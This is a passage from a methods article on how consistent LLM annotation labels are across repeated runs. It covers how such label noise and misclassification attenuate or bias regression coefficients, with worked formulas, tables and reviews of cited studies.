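| | GPT-3.5-turbo | 93.0% | 0.91 | 65.3% |

In the yes-or-no task, the labels were far more stable than in the worked example. With GPT-4o-mini, only 3.8% of sentences ever changed label between runs. For those sentences, the less common label appeared in about 18% of runs on average.

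On the harder five-label task, GPT-4o-mini gave 44% of the central-bank sentences at least two different labels. The newer model was less consistent than the older one on this task. Both models had lower agreement for the "mostly" categories than for "neutral". Kappa counts a change from "hawkish" to "mostly hawkish" as a full disagreement, so a version of alpha that accounts for the order of the categories would probably be higher.

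Some runs were also unusual in ways the averages don't show. Agreement between pairs of GPT-4o-mini runs on the central-bank task had a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points and fell as low as 72%. If each sentence's label had changed independently of the others, the standard deviation would have been below one point, so some runs must have differed from the rest on many sentences at once. There is no sign of this on the forward-looking task, where the standard deviation was 0.09 points, about what independent changes would produce. Wang and Wang spread their runs over 50 days, so a temporary change on OpenAI's servers may be the cause, but the agreement figures can't confirm it. Such runs matter because a shift that affects a whole run may not cancel out across thousands of texts, as independent changes largely do.

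GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo each gave consistent labels across runs, with kappas above 0.9, but their labels differed from each other. GPT-4o-mini labeled 24% of the MD&A sentences forward-looking and GPT-3.5-turbo labeled 18%, so at least one of these shares must be wrong.

Wang and Wang used GPT-4o only to forecast companies' earnings. Its forecasts of whether earnings would rise or fall were nearly as stable as the yes-or-no labels, with a kappa of 0.98. The forecast amounts were identical in all 50 runs for only 29% of companies, but two runs differed by 2% on average. For numerical outputs, the size of the differences is a more useful measure of agreement than a count of exact matches.

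### Other models, before and since

Those three models are now old, and the first warnings came even earlier. In *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, Reiss (2023) had gpt-3.5-turbo decide whether 234 German website texts were news. Reiss tested ten versions of the instructions at temperatures of 0.25 and 1, repeating each combination ten times, for a total of 46,800 requests. At the lower temperature, alpha between repeated runs was above 0.9. At a temperature of 1, it reached the 0.8 threshold only when each label was the majority of five runs.

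Small changes to the instructions reduced agreement more than rerunning the same instructions did. When Reiss replaced "classify" with "rate" and changed nothing else, alpha between the two versions was at most 0.6. Alpha averaged 0.43 between pairs of the ten instructions. Reruns at a low temperature were fairly reliable even in 2023, although people sometimes cite this study as evidence that they are unreliable.

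A later experiment by Xue, Xiao, Liu and Wilson (2026), cited in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), found a similar effect of temperature. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored each written answer five times, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.985 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1. Many current models no longer accept a temperature setting, so the second figure may be more relevant to researchers who use them, although providers' defaults differ.

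Thomas, Romasanta and Pujol Priego (2026), in *Jagged competencies*, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral over fifteen weeks with the same prompts and texts. They found significant differences in consistency between the models, but also deterministic behavior under narrow, well-defined conditions. They concluded that researchers have to test a model's limits for each task, which fits the gap between Wang and Wang's easiest and hardest tasks.

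Several studies from 2026 repeat runs with newer models, usually only two or three times:

- Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, applied a codebook of 72 categories to 2,494 messages from teachers. They chose five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and ran four of them twice. Depending on the model, 71% to 99% of messages got exactly the same set of categories both times, and kappa ranged from 0.87 to 0.995.
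- *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), which also lets models assign several categories to a text, reports an average alpha between 0.76 and 0.92 for three runs of the same model.
- In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods*, three models gave 81% to 89% of items the same label in all three runs. That corresponds to an agreement between two runs of at most 87% to 93%.
- *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) had models rate answers to 30 questions three times. Fleiss' kappa was 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5.

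In Suzuki's test on medical-device documents, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 gave different labels 8% of the time, with a 95% interval from 4% to 13%. The passages cited as evidence varied more than the labels. For up to 30 of the 70 requests, depending on the deployment, all five runs agreed on the label but did not all cite the same passages.

Most of these figures are below Wang and Wang's 0.97, but they come from harder tasks and often longer texts, and in several cases the researchers could not set the temperature to zero. The lower figures therefore don't show that newer models are less consistent. The studies also define a match differently. Liu and colleagues' messages have about two categories each, so one added category prevents an exact match even when the decisions on the other 71 categories agree. *Who Writes the Codebook?* counts two runs as agreeing if neither assigns a category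 to a text, and the models left between a quarter and two fifths of the texts without any, so part of the measured consistency comes from texts that neither run categorized.

Numerical scores can also be very stable. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officer of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They sent each of 6,075 prompts three times. Differences between prompts accounted for about 96% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated answers to the same prompt accounted for the other 4%. The standard deviation of the answers to the same prompt averaged 2.2 points.

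This 96% is an intraclass correlation of 0.958. It is comparable to kappa for a yes-or-no label because both give the share of variance that is stable across repeated runs. In the worked example, that share is 77.5%. However, Graham and colleagues' prompts may have made the answers unusually stable. Where possible, the prompts included the real officer's earlier ratings and the model's own earlier forecasts for that person, which probably brought all three answers closer together. The three answers also came from a single set of runs that began in April 2026, and Graham and colleagues expect a later rerun to give different numbers.

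### Comparison with human coders

Wang and Wang also compared agreement between runs with agreement between people. Their news sentences come from Financial PhraseBank, a public dataset in which 16 annotators with a background in finance labeled sentences as good, bad or neutral news for a company's share price. Five to eight of them labeled each sentence. Wang and Wang measured agreement as the share of annotators, or of the 50 runs, that chose the most common label.

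GPT-4o-mini was more consistent than the annotators on 52.5% of sentences, less consistent on 4.8%, and tied with them on the rest. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the first two figures were 51.8% and 8.4%. The annotators were unanimous on fewer than half of the sentences. Where the annotators disagreed, the models were 96.8% to 98.3% consistent, only slightly less than on the unanimous sentences.

This comparison favors the models, because it compares several people with repeated runs of one model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera criticize earlier work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling for the opposite mismatch, since it compared several different models with a single pool of crowd workers. They argue that a fair test would have the same sources of variation on both sides, so several models should be compared with several pools of coders. By the same logic, repeated runs of one model should be compared with one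 person labeling the same texts more than once.

Few studies collect that kind of human data. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), a study of how readers divide Sumerian myths into segments, ran three models ten times each and had one expert annotate every myth three times. The expert waited between five weeks and ten months before repeating a myth, to limit the effect of memory. The repeated annotations and the repeated model runs still don't measure quite the same thing, because people can change their minds over months, while the model runs followed one another almost immediately. The study treats them as different kinds of reliability.

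The gap between model and human agreement is much smaller when different models are compared, rather than repeated runs of one model. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, alpha between models was 0.66 to 0.72, well below the alpha for repeated runs of most single models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated 14 coding tasks from political science and found an average alpha of 0.61 among people in the seven tasks where they agreed most. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but much of the models' apparent advantage in Wang and Wang's comparison probably comes from using the same model for every run.

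Wang and Wang suggest that the models draw firmer boundaries between categories than people do. Those boundaries can still be in the wrong place, and a model may give the same label on every run to a sentence that eight people would read in two ways. Rerunning a model is therefore a poor way to find texts that people would consider ambiguous.

### Stable accuracy with changing labels

Researchers often check a model against a hand-coded sample and report an F1 score. For a yes-or-no label it is

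$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct "yes" labels, $FP$ the number of wrong "yes" labels and $FN$ the number of texts that should have been "yes" but were not. A perfect set of labels scores 1. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran Gemma 4 three times on a task about political advertising and got scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. These are almost identical, though also rather low. As they point out, stable scores can coexist with different errors in each run.

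F1 depends only on totals, so if one text changes from a correct "yes" to a wrong "no" and another changes the opposite way, the score stays the same. In a large collection, most changes cancel out like this. Suppose the worked example contains 10,000 texts, the model's usual label is correct for every clear case, and half of the ambiguous texts are truly "yes". Two runs then disagree on about 1,020 texts, but F1 is about 0.89 in both, with a standard deviation of 0.003 from run to run. The number of "yes" labels varies by about 23 around an average of 3,470.

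Label changes between runs cancel out much less in small groups. If the hand-coded sample has 500 texts instead of 10,000, the standard deviation of F1 rises to about 0.015. For a single company with 57 sentences of the same mix, the share of "yes" labels has a standard deviation of three percentage points. Scores for the whole collection can therefore be steady while the values for individual companies, which go into the regression, change noticeably.

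Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, used GPT-5.4 to screen 1,131 records for their review of research on the social meaning of gaze. The model decided from titles and abstracts which records deserved a full reading. Two runs with the same procedure agreed on 91.7% of records, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83. Each run kept 42% to 45% of the records and found 82.3% to 82.9% of the 316 studies that people later confirmed as relevant.

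The two runs had nearly the same totals but disagreed on 94 records, 29 of which were confirmed relevant studies that only one run had kept. The two success rates are so close that the 29 must have split 15 to 14. Reviewers relying on either run alone would therefore have missed at least 14 relevant studies that the other run found.

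## What label noise does to a regression coefficient

A label can enter a regression as a predictor, as when the tone of a filing predicts earnings, or as the outcome, as when a company's size predicts the tone of its filing. Run-level noise shrinks the coefficient in the first case. In the second, it only makes the coefficient less precise. Both results follow from the earlier split of a label into the correct label $c_i$, the persistent error $d_i$ and the run-level noise $e_{ir}$. For text $i$ in run $r$,

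$$L_{ir} = c_i + d_i + e_{ir}$$

For a yes-or-no label, coded as 1 or 0, the first two parts add up to $p_i$, the probability that the model returns "yes". This is also the text's average label over many runs.

The noise $e_{ir}$ averages zero for every text because it is defined as the deviation from that text's average. It is therefore uncorrelated with $p_i$ and with anything else fixed before the run, such as company size.

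The total error, $d_i + e_{ir}$, does not have this property. As *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) points out, misclassification always moves a case from its true category to another. An error on a text that is truly "yes" can only lower the label, and an error on a true "no" can only raise it, so the error depends on the correct value. The textbook formulas for measurement error assume no such dependence, so they generally don't work for errors relative to the correct label, although they do work for noise around the average label.

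### The label as a predictor

Take the worked example from the previous section, in which 60% of texts are a clear "no", 30% a clear "yes" and 10% ambiguous. Suppose each text is a news report about a company, "yes" means good news, and $Y_i$ is the company's share-price return on the following day. With labels from a single run, the regression coefficient is

$$b_1 = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y, L)}{\text{Var}(L)}$$

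The noise doesn't change the numerator. The next day's return doesn't depend on which token a server picked when a researcher labeled the report years later, so $\text{Cov}(Y, e) = 0$ and $\text{Cov}(Y, L) = \text{Cov}(Y, p)$.

It does increase the denominator. A label that is "yes" with probability $p_i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$ across runs, which adds to the variance between texts:

$$\text{Var}(L) = \text{Var}(p) + \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i) = 0.176 + 0.051 = 0.227$$

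Now let $\bar{b} = \text{Cov}(Y,p)/\text{Var}(p)$ be the coefficient from a regression on the average label over many runs. Then

$$b_1 = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,p)}{\text{Var}(L)} = \bar{b} \times \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\text{Var}(L)} = \bar{b} \times \kappa$$

The last step holds because two runs agree with probability $P_o = 1 - 2 \times \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)$, while chance agreement is $P_e = 1 - 2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = 1 - 2\,\text{Var}(L)$. Substituting both into the formula for kappa gives $\text{Var}(p)/\text{Var}(L)$.

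Kappa is 0.775 in the example, so the one-run coefficient is about 22% smaller than the coefficient on the average label. If the coefficient on the average label is a 2 percentage point higher return for good news, the one-run coefficient is 1.55 points on average. For scores such as −1, 0 and +1, the same proof works with the intraclass correlation in place of kappa.

Econometricians call this shrinkage attenuation. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, gives the general factor as the variance of the true variable divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. He calls the tendency of estimates to be smaller than expected the "Iron Law of Econometrics". He also cites a review of studies on how schooling affects earnings, in which measurement error often lowered the coefficient by 25% to 33%. The shrinkage in the worked example is close to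 that range, but real labels can be much less noisy. At the kappa of 0.97 that Wang and Wang found for forward-looking sentences with GPT-4o-mini, the shrinkage is 3%.

Fang and colleagues simulated a regression of students' performance on how specific their goals were, with a true slope of 0.50. The estimated slope was 0.49 without errors and 0.29 with random noise in the specificity scores. Adding one point to every score left the estimate at 0.49 and changed only the intercept. A model that scores every text too high by the same amount therefore doesn't change the estimated slope.

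Researchers usually don't know how noisy a predictor is, but they can bound its coefficient by running the regression in both directions, as Hausman explains. Regressing the outcome on the label gives a coefficient that is too small, and regressing the label on the outcome and inverting the result gives one that is too large. The ratio of the first to the second is $R^2$, the share of variance that the regression explains. If $R^2$ is 0.3, the upper bound is more than three times the lower one. If $R^2$ is 0.01, which can easily happen with daily returns, the upper bound is a hundred times the lower one. A second run of the model is far more informative because it measures the run-level noise directly.

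It does not measure persistent error, however, and the coefficient on the average label may itself be wrong. Suppose the model's usual label is correct for every clear text, half of the ambiguous texts are truly "yes", and returns depend on the correct label but are otherwise unrelated to the model's errors. The one-run coefficient is then the true coefficient multiplied by

$$P(c=1 \mid L=1) - P(c=1 \mid L=0) = 0.893 - 0.061 = 0.832$$

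The shrinkage is 17% rather than 22% because the coefficient on the average label is about 7% too large here. Clear "yes" texts average 0.95 instead of 1, and clear "no" texts average 0.02 instead of 0. This smaller range makes the slope steeper, which offsets part of the attenuation.

Rare categories can make the shrinkage much worse. Suppose only 5% of texts are truly "yes", and the model misses 10% of those and wrongly labels 4% of the others "yes". The model labels almost 96% of the texts correctly. But the false positives come from a group nineteen times as large, so nearly half of the texts labeled "yes" are really "no", and the coefficient falls to 54% of its true value.

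### Controls and fixed effects

Most regressions also include controls, such as company size. Controls explain part of the stable differences between labels, but they cannot explain run-level noise. Noise therefore makes up a larger share of the variation left after the controls than of the label's total variation.

To get the size of the effect, regress the label on the controls and call the explained share of its variance $R^2$. By a standard result, the Frisch–Waugh theorem, the label's coefficient in the full regression depends only on the part that the controls leave unexplained. Sørensen (2025), in *Bias of the OLS estimator when the regressor is measured with error*, a lecture note, uses this result to show that the simple attenuation formula still applies to that remainder, as long as the controls themselves contain no error. The remainder has variance $(1-R^2)\,\text{Var}(L)$. All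 of the noise is still in it, with variance $(1-\kappa)\,\text{Var}(L)$, so the stable part is the difference between the two, and the attenuation factor becomes

$$\frac{(1-R^2) - (1-\kappa)}{1-R^2} = \frac{\kappa - R^2}{1-R^2}$$

| $R^2$ of the label on the controls | Factor if kappa is 0.775 | Factor if kappa is 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
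| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

When labels are very consistent, adding controls barely increases the shrinkage of the coefficient. At a kappa of 0.775, the coefficient shrinks by 22% without controls, by 32% with controls that explain 30% of the variance in the labels, and by 75% with controls that explain 70%.

Company fixed effects are an extreme case because they give each company its own intercept, so the regression compares each company only with itself in other years. If a company describes its business in much the same way every year, the fixed effects absorb most of the real variation in tone and leave the noise. Suppose 90% of the variance in measured tone is stable across runs and the fixed effects explain 70% of the total variance. The factor is then $(0.9-0.7)/(1-0.7) = 0.67$, so adding fixed effects increases the shrinkage from 10% to 33%. With only a few years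 per company, fixed effects also fit some of the noise by chance, so the researcher should use the adjusted $R^2$ in this formula.

Griliches and Hausman, in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data*, describe the typical symptom of measurement error, which is a coefficient that looks too low and loses its significance when the researcher adds fixed effects. Noisy labels can produce this pattern, but it may also appear because the original relationship came from lasting differences between companies.

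Label noise also shrinks the coefficients on squared terms. According to *Endogenous Treatment*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, the attenuation factor for a squared predictor is roughly the square of the original factor, so 0.9 becomes about 0.81. A study testing for a curved relationship between tone and earnings therefore needs more consistent labels than one testing for a straight line.

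### The label as an outcome

Now suppose the label is on the left-hand side, and a researcher asks whether large companies get more good news than small ones. If $X_i$ is company size, the coefficient is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(X, L)}{\text{Var}(X)} = \frac{\text{Cov}(X, p)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

because the noise is unrelated to size. The noisy label no longer appears in the denominator, so nothing shrinks, and the one-run coefficient equals the coefficient on the average label, apart from chance variation. The noise only adds to the scatter around the regression line. If company size explains little of that scatter, the standard error grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$. In the worked example, it is about 14% larger than with the average label, and the researcher would need about 29% more texts to make up for it.

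Textbooks often summarize this as a rule that noise in the outcome costs precision but causes no bias. For yes-or-no labels, the rule holds for run-level noise around the average label but not for mistakes around the correct one. Let $a_0$ be the share of true "no" texts that get a "yes", and $a_1$ the share of true "yes" texts that get a "no". If neither rate depends on $X$, then

$$P(L=1 \mid X) = a_0 + (1 - a_0 - a_1)\,P(c=1 \mid X)$$

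Label errors therefore multiply any true difference in the share of "yes" texts by $1 - a_0 - a_1$. In the worked example, again with half of the ambiguous texts truly "yes", the error rates are 5.7% and 11.4%, so the factor is 0.83. A true difference of 10 percentage points between large and small companies would appear as 8.3 points.

More runs would not change that figure, because an ambiguous text's average label would still be 0.5. When the label is the outcome, the coefficient is as biased with the average of a thousand runs as with a single run.

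A rare category is less of a problem when the labels are the outcome. With error rates of 4% and 10%, the coefficient shrinks by 14% (a factor of 0.86) whether the category makes up 5% or 50% of the texts. When the same labels are the predictor, the coefficient shrinks by nearly half if the category makes up 5% of the texts.

These formulas are for linear regression, but many researchers model yes-or-no outcomes with logit or probit, which fit a curve that stays between 0 and 1. Misclassification changes both the shape and the height of that curve, so no simple factor describes the bias. Hausman reports simulations from earlier joint work in which misclassifying as little as 2% of the outcomes caused significant bias, even in large samples. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a drug trial in which annotators label adverse events. The true logit coefficient was 1.0, but labels with purely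 random errors gave an estimate of about 0.62.

### Averaging many sentences per company

A study of company filings rarely uses single labels. It averages dozens or hundreds of them into one value per company, and independent noise largely cancels out in the average. If the noise in a single label has variance $v$, the noise in the average of $n$ labels has variance $v/n$. The attenuation factor for a company's average is then

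$$\frac{\text{variance between companies}}{\text{variance between companies} + v/n}$$

where the variance between companies refers to their averages over many runs. In the worked example, $v$ is 0.051, which gives the standard deviation of three percentage points already mentioned for a company with 57 sentences. How much that matters depends on how far apart the companies are:

| Sentences per company | Factor if companies' shares have a standard deviation of 10 points | Factor if the standard deviation is 5 points |
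|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 57 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Averaging the labels of 57 sentences per company reduces the shrinkage from 22% for single texts to 8% if companies differ a lot, but raises it to 26% if they are fairly similar. Averaging removes noise, but it also removes differences between sentences of the same company, so the shrinkage depends on how large the differences between companies are relative to the remaining noise.

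The average filing length understates the noise when some filings are short. If half of the companies have 10 sentences and half have 104, the average is still 57, but the average noise variance is about three times what it would be if every company had 57. When the standard deviation is 10 points, this lowers the factor from 0.92 to 0.78.

Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, derive a similar formula for a broader problem. They consider a monthly index of economic policy uncertainty, based on the share of newspaper articles that contain certain terms. A month with true rate $\theta_i$ produces a limited number of articles, $C_i$, so the observed share varies by chance even if a computer counts every term perfectly. The attenuation factor is

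$$\frac{\text{Var}(\theta)}{\text{Var}(\theta) + E[1/C]\; E[\theta(1-\theta)]}$$

where $E$ stands for an average over months. The noise per text is now $\theta(1-\theta)$, which would be about 0.22 in the worked example, compared with 0.051 for run-level noise alone. Which figure applies depends on the research question. A study of what companies wrote in their filings can label every sentence, and only the run-level noise counts. If the filing is meant to reveal something broader, such as how optimistic the managers really are, its sentences are a small sample of what they might have written. Sampling noise is then the larger problem, and even perfectly repeatable labels would not remove it.

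### Hypothesis tests

Researchers usually test whether a coefficient is zero by dividing it by its standard error. They call the coefficient significant if the result, the t-statistic, is above about 2 or below about -2. If the coefficient on the average label is zero, the one-run coefficient is also zero, because it is the first coefficient multiplied by kappa. Independent noise therefore leaves the false positive rate at its usual 5%.

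Label noise reduces power, the chance of detecting a relationship that exists. When the relationship is weak, noise multiplies the expected t-statistic by $\sqrt{\kappa}$, whether the label is the outcome or a predictor. Noise in the outcome increases the standard error, while noise in a predictor reduces the coefficient by more than it reduces the standard error. In the worked example, the factor is 0.88, so a study with an 80% chance of finding an effect using the average label has a 69% chance using labels from one run.

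The ordinary standard error already includes the run-level noise, because software calculates it from scatter that contains that noise. For a weak relationship, the standard deviation of the coefficient across reruns is $\sqrt{1-\kappa}$ times the reported standard error. That is 0.47 standard errors in the worked example and 0.17 at a kappa of 0.97. The difference between two runs varies more, with a standard deviation of 0.67 standard errors in the example. A t-statistic of 2.0 in one run could easily be 1.5 or 2.5 in the next, which can move a result across the significance threshold. A researcher who widened the standard error to allow for this would count the same noise twice. This holds for a run chosen in advance, not for the most favorable of several.

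*How measurement error affects inference in linear regression* (Meijer, Oczkowski and Wansbeek, 2020) compares the t-statistics from a perfect predictor, a noisy predictor, and a noisy predictor after correction. If only one predictor is noisy, and the noise is normally distributed and its size is known, the t-statistic is largest with the perfect predictor and smallest after the correction. The correction makes the coefficient larger but increases its standard error proportionally more. It therefore cannot make an insignificant coefficient significant, and it may make a borderline significant one insignificant.

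Label noise affects confidence intervals more than it affects tests of whether a coefficient is zero. Battaglia and colleagues found that when noise in the predictor and ordinary sampling error are of similar importance, the usual intervals have about the right width but are centered in the wrong place. The problem gets worse with more data, because the interval narrows while the shrinkage stays the same. Suppose the noise shrinks the coefficient by 8%. If the coefficient is three standard errors from zero, the shift is only a quarter of a standard error, and a 95% interval still contains the correct value about 94% of the time. If it is 20 standard errors from zero, the test will still correctly reject zero, but the shift is 1.6 standard errors and the interval contains the correct value only about 64% of the time.

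The protection against false positives also covers only the label's own coefficient. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether company size predicts earnings and uses tone as a control, because large companies write more positive reports. If tone is noisy, the regression removes only part of its influence and attributes some of the rest to size. Abel (2018), in *Classical Measurement Error with Several Regressors*, calls this weight shifting. If size has no effect of its own, its coefficient comes out as

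$$(1-\lambda)\,\beta\,\delta$$

where $\lambda$ is the attenuation factor for tone, $\beta$ the effect of tone on earnings and $\delta$ the slope of tone on size. With $\lambda$ at 0.68, about a third of the spurious relationship survives. If size had a t-statistic of 10 before the researcher controlled for tone, it would still have one of about 2.7 afterwards, and would count as significant. Nutrition researchers have the same difficulty with diets that people report inaccurately. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* warns that imprecise covariates can bias the main effect in any direction and make its test invalid.

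### Errors shared by a whole run

All of this assumes that the noise in each text's label is independent of the noise in the others. But some errors affect a whole run. A change on the provider's servers might make a model slightly more likely to output "positive" for a day, and some runs in Wang and Wang's central-bank labels differed from the others on many sentences.

If the shift is the same for every text, it changes only the intercept, as in the simulation by Fang and colleagues. If it affects some texts more than others, it can bias the slope. Suppose that in one run the model labels sentences from loss-making companies "positive" 2 percentage points more often than usual, and leaves other companies' labels unchanged. The coefficient from regressing the label on an indicator for losses is then off by 2 points, however many sentences the regression includes. Those 2 points are about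 two standard errors with 10,000 sentences, half of them from loss-making companies, and about 21 with a million.

The standard error cannot reflect this kind of noise, because within a single run the shift looks the same as a real difference between companies. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate people's exposure to a hazard, and *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* treats errors shared by many subjects separately from independent ones. For text labels, several runs on different days can reveal a shared shift if the shift differs between days.

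### Errors related to other variables

Persistent errors cause the most trouble when they are related to the other variables in the regression. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, give the exact condition. Let $\Delta_i = L_i - c_i$ be the total error in a label. With the label as the outcome, the regression uses $c_i + \Delta_i$ in place of $c_i$, and the coefficient of a sum is the sum of the coefficients:

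$$\beta = \beta^* + \lambda_{\Delta \mid W}$$

Here $\beta^*$ is the coefficient that correct labels would give, and $\lambda_{\Delta \mid W}$ is the coefficient from regressing the errors on the covariates $W$. The bias is zero only if $\lambda_{\Delta \mid W}$ is zero. The misclassification formula above is a special case. Even if the error rates don't depend on $W$, a group with more texts whose correct label is "yes" has more downward errors, so the errors are related to $W$ through the correct label.

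With the label as the predictor, the result has two parts:

$$\alpha = \lambda_{c \mid L}\,\alpha^* + \lambda_{\eta \mid L}$$

The factor $\lambda_{c \mid L}$ is the slope of the correct label on the model's label. This slope was 0.832 in the worked example. The second term is the slope of $\eta$ on the model's label, where $\eta$ is the part of the outcome that the correct label doesn't explain. It is zero if the model's errors are unrelated to the outcome. Otherwise, it can raise the coefficient, lower it or reverse its sign.

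Labels that are 98% accurate can still create a false association between tone and later earnings. Suppose half of the companies in a sample go on to raise their earnings and half do not, and 30% of the sentences in each group are truly positive, so tone and later earnings are unrelated. The model labels every positive sentence correctly. But it also mislabels some of the other sentences as positive: 5% of them for companies whose earnings later rise and 1% for the rest, perhaps because it learned about some of the successful companies in training.

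When the label is the outcome, the estimated difference between the groups is $0.7 \times (0.05 - 0.01)$, or 2.8 percentage points, although the true difference is zero. When the label is the predictor, companies appear 3.2 percentage points more likely to raise their earnings after a positive sentence. With 10,000 sentences, either coefficient is about three standard errors from zero, and more data makes the false result more significant. If the model gives the same labels in every run, kappa is 1 whether or not this bias is present.

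*Benchmark Illusion* shows that the direction of the bias depends on which patients are mislabeled. An annotator who missed adverse events only among patients who took the drug produced a coefficient of 0.37 instead of 1.0, which made the drug look safer than it was. One who missed them only in the control group produced 1.43. A third annotator, whose errors were random, scored worse than both on the usual accuracy measures, but its estimate of 0.62 was the closest to the true value.

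Egami and Shin (2026) explain in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* why accuracy is a poor guide to bias. When the label is a predictor, they express the bias in the regression's estimating equation as an average over all texts, where each text contributes its label error multiplied by the difference the label makes to the equation for that text. High accuracy means the error is zero for most texts. But the difference the label makes depends on the text's outcome, so a few errors concentrated among texts with unusual outcomes can matter more than many errors scattered at random.

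Ludwig and colleagues also prove a more general result: if a model's score for every text is within some small distance of the correct value, that distance limits the bias but doesn't rule it out, because the errors may still be correlated with the covariates. They conclude that a model's labels are guaranteed to be safe to use in every regression only if they match the correct values exactly. Imperfect labels may do little harm in a particular study, but the researcher cannot know that from the model's accuracy.

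*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) states that even a model with 95% accuracy can cause arbitrary bias. The bias can go in either direction, but its size is limited. If 5% of yes-or-no labels are wrong and the regression compares two equally large groups, the estimated difference in their shares of yes labels can be off by at most 10 percentage points. That is still enough to create or hide many of the effects that social scientists study. The error can be much larger when one group is small, since a group that makes up 5% of the texts could have every label wrong.

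Run-level noise is harmless in this respect if it is unrelated to the covariates. Two common shortcuts can break that condition. One is labeling the texts in date order, as discussed earlier. The other is asking the model for both sides of the regression in a single request, for instance how optimistic a manager sounds and how risky the company's strategy is. If the model reads an ambiguous passage favorably in that run, both answers may move together, and the noise then creates a relationship in the regression. Hausman notes that errors on both sides cause no bias beyond the usual attenuation if they are independent of each other. Separate requests make the run-level noise independent, although persistent errors in the two labels may still be related.

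### A few influential texts

The formulas also assume a large sample in which no small group of texts dominates the result. A text has high leverage if its covariates are unusual, which gives its label a large weight in the coefficient. Suppose a researcher compares 10 speeches by one politician with 990 speeches by others. Changing one of the 990 labels moves the difference between the groups by about 0.1 percentage points, but changing one of the 10 moves it by 10 points.

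If the model labels the 990 speeches "no" in every run and chooses at random for the other 10, two runs agree on 99.5% of speeches, but the coefficient has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points from run to run. The classic standard error assumes equal scatter everywhere, so it spreads the noise from the 10 speeches over all 1,000 and comes out at about 1.6 points, a tenth of what it should be. A standard error that allows for unequal scatter is close to the right size on average, but it is unreliable because it rests on only 10 speeches. Kappa, at about 0.50, is a better warning sign than raw agreement. Rerunning the regression with the labels from each run shows directly how much the coefficient varies.

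## What studies find when they rerun the regression

Wang and Wang ran the largest test of how differences between runs affect regressions, a simulation with 10 million regressions. In 97.35% of them, using a measure from one run led to the same conclusion about statistical significance as using the measure that the simulation treated as true. Studies that used repeated runs to form portfolios or analyze political data report larger effects. The findings differ mostly because of how noisy the measures were and how close the results were to the significance threshold.

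### Ten million simulated regressions

The simulation uses the length of summaries, not class labels. GPT-4o-mini had summarized 1,000 MD&As 50 times each, and Wang and Wang divided the length of each summary by the length of the full MD&A. A low ratio suggests a bloated text, because the model could condense it a lot. They then proceeded as follows:

1. For every MD&A, they drew one of its 50 summary lengths at random. The 1,000 draws together make up one synthetic run, and they created 1,001 of these.
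2. They picked one synthetic run at random and declared its ratios to be the truth.
3. They generated an artificial outcome from the true ratios.
4. They regressed the outcome on the true ratios, which gave a benchmark coefficient and t-statistic.
5. They regressed the same outcome on the ratios from each of the other 1,000 runs and compared the results with the benchmark.
6. They repeated the whole procedure 10,000 times.

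The outcome for MD&A $i$ was

$$y_i = 0.2\,X_i + 0.005\,S_i + u_i$$

where $S_i$ is the true ratio, $X_i$ is a control variable that correlates with it at 0.5, and $u_i$ is random error. Both variables have a standard deviation of 1, and the error's standard deviation is about 0.41. Wang and Wang made the effect of the ratio small on purpose, to imitate a relationship that is hard to detect.

The coefficients from the reruns were close to the benchmark coefficients, with no visible bias. In 1.28% of the regressions, the rerun was significant and the benchmark was not, which Wang and Wang count as a Type I error. In 1.38%, the benchmark was significant and the rerun was not, which they count as a Type II error. A significant rerun almost never had the wrong sign. Wang and Wang conclude that researchers can safely use such measures in regressions, even to study subtle effects.

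### What the 97% is made of

These error rates measure how often two regressions disagreed, not how often either was wrong about the true effect. A Type I error normally means finding an effect where none exists, but that could not happen in this simulation because the true effect was always 0.005.

The effect was also so small that the reruns were likely to agree on significance. With 1,000 MD&As, the standard error of the coefficient is about 0.015, three times the effect, so a test will detect the effect in only about 6% of samples. This matches Wang and Wang's results, where about 6.3% of the reruns were significant. Always answering "not significant" without looking at the data would therefore have agreed with the benchmark about 94% of the time.

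But the rerun failed to confirm about 22% of the benchmark regressions that were significant (1.38 out of 6.35). Treating "significant" and "not significant" as labels gives a kappa of about 0.78, well below what the 97% suggests.

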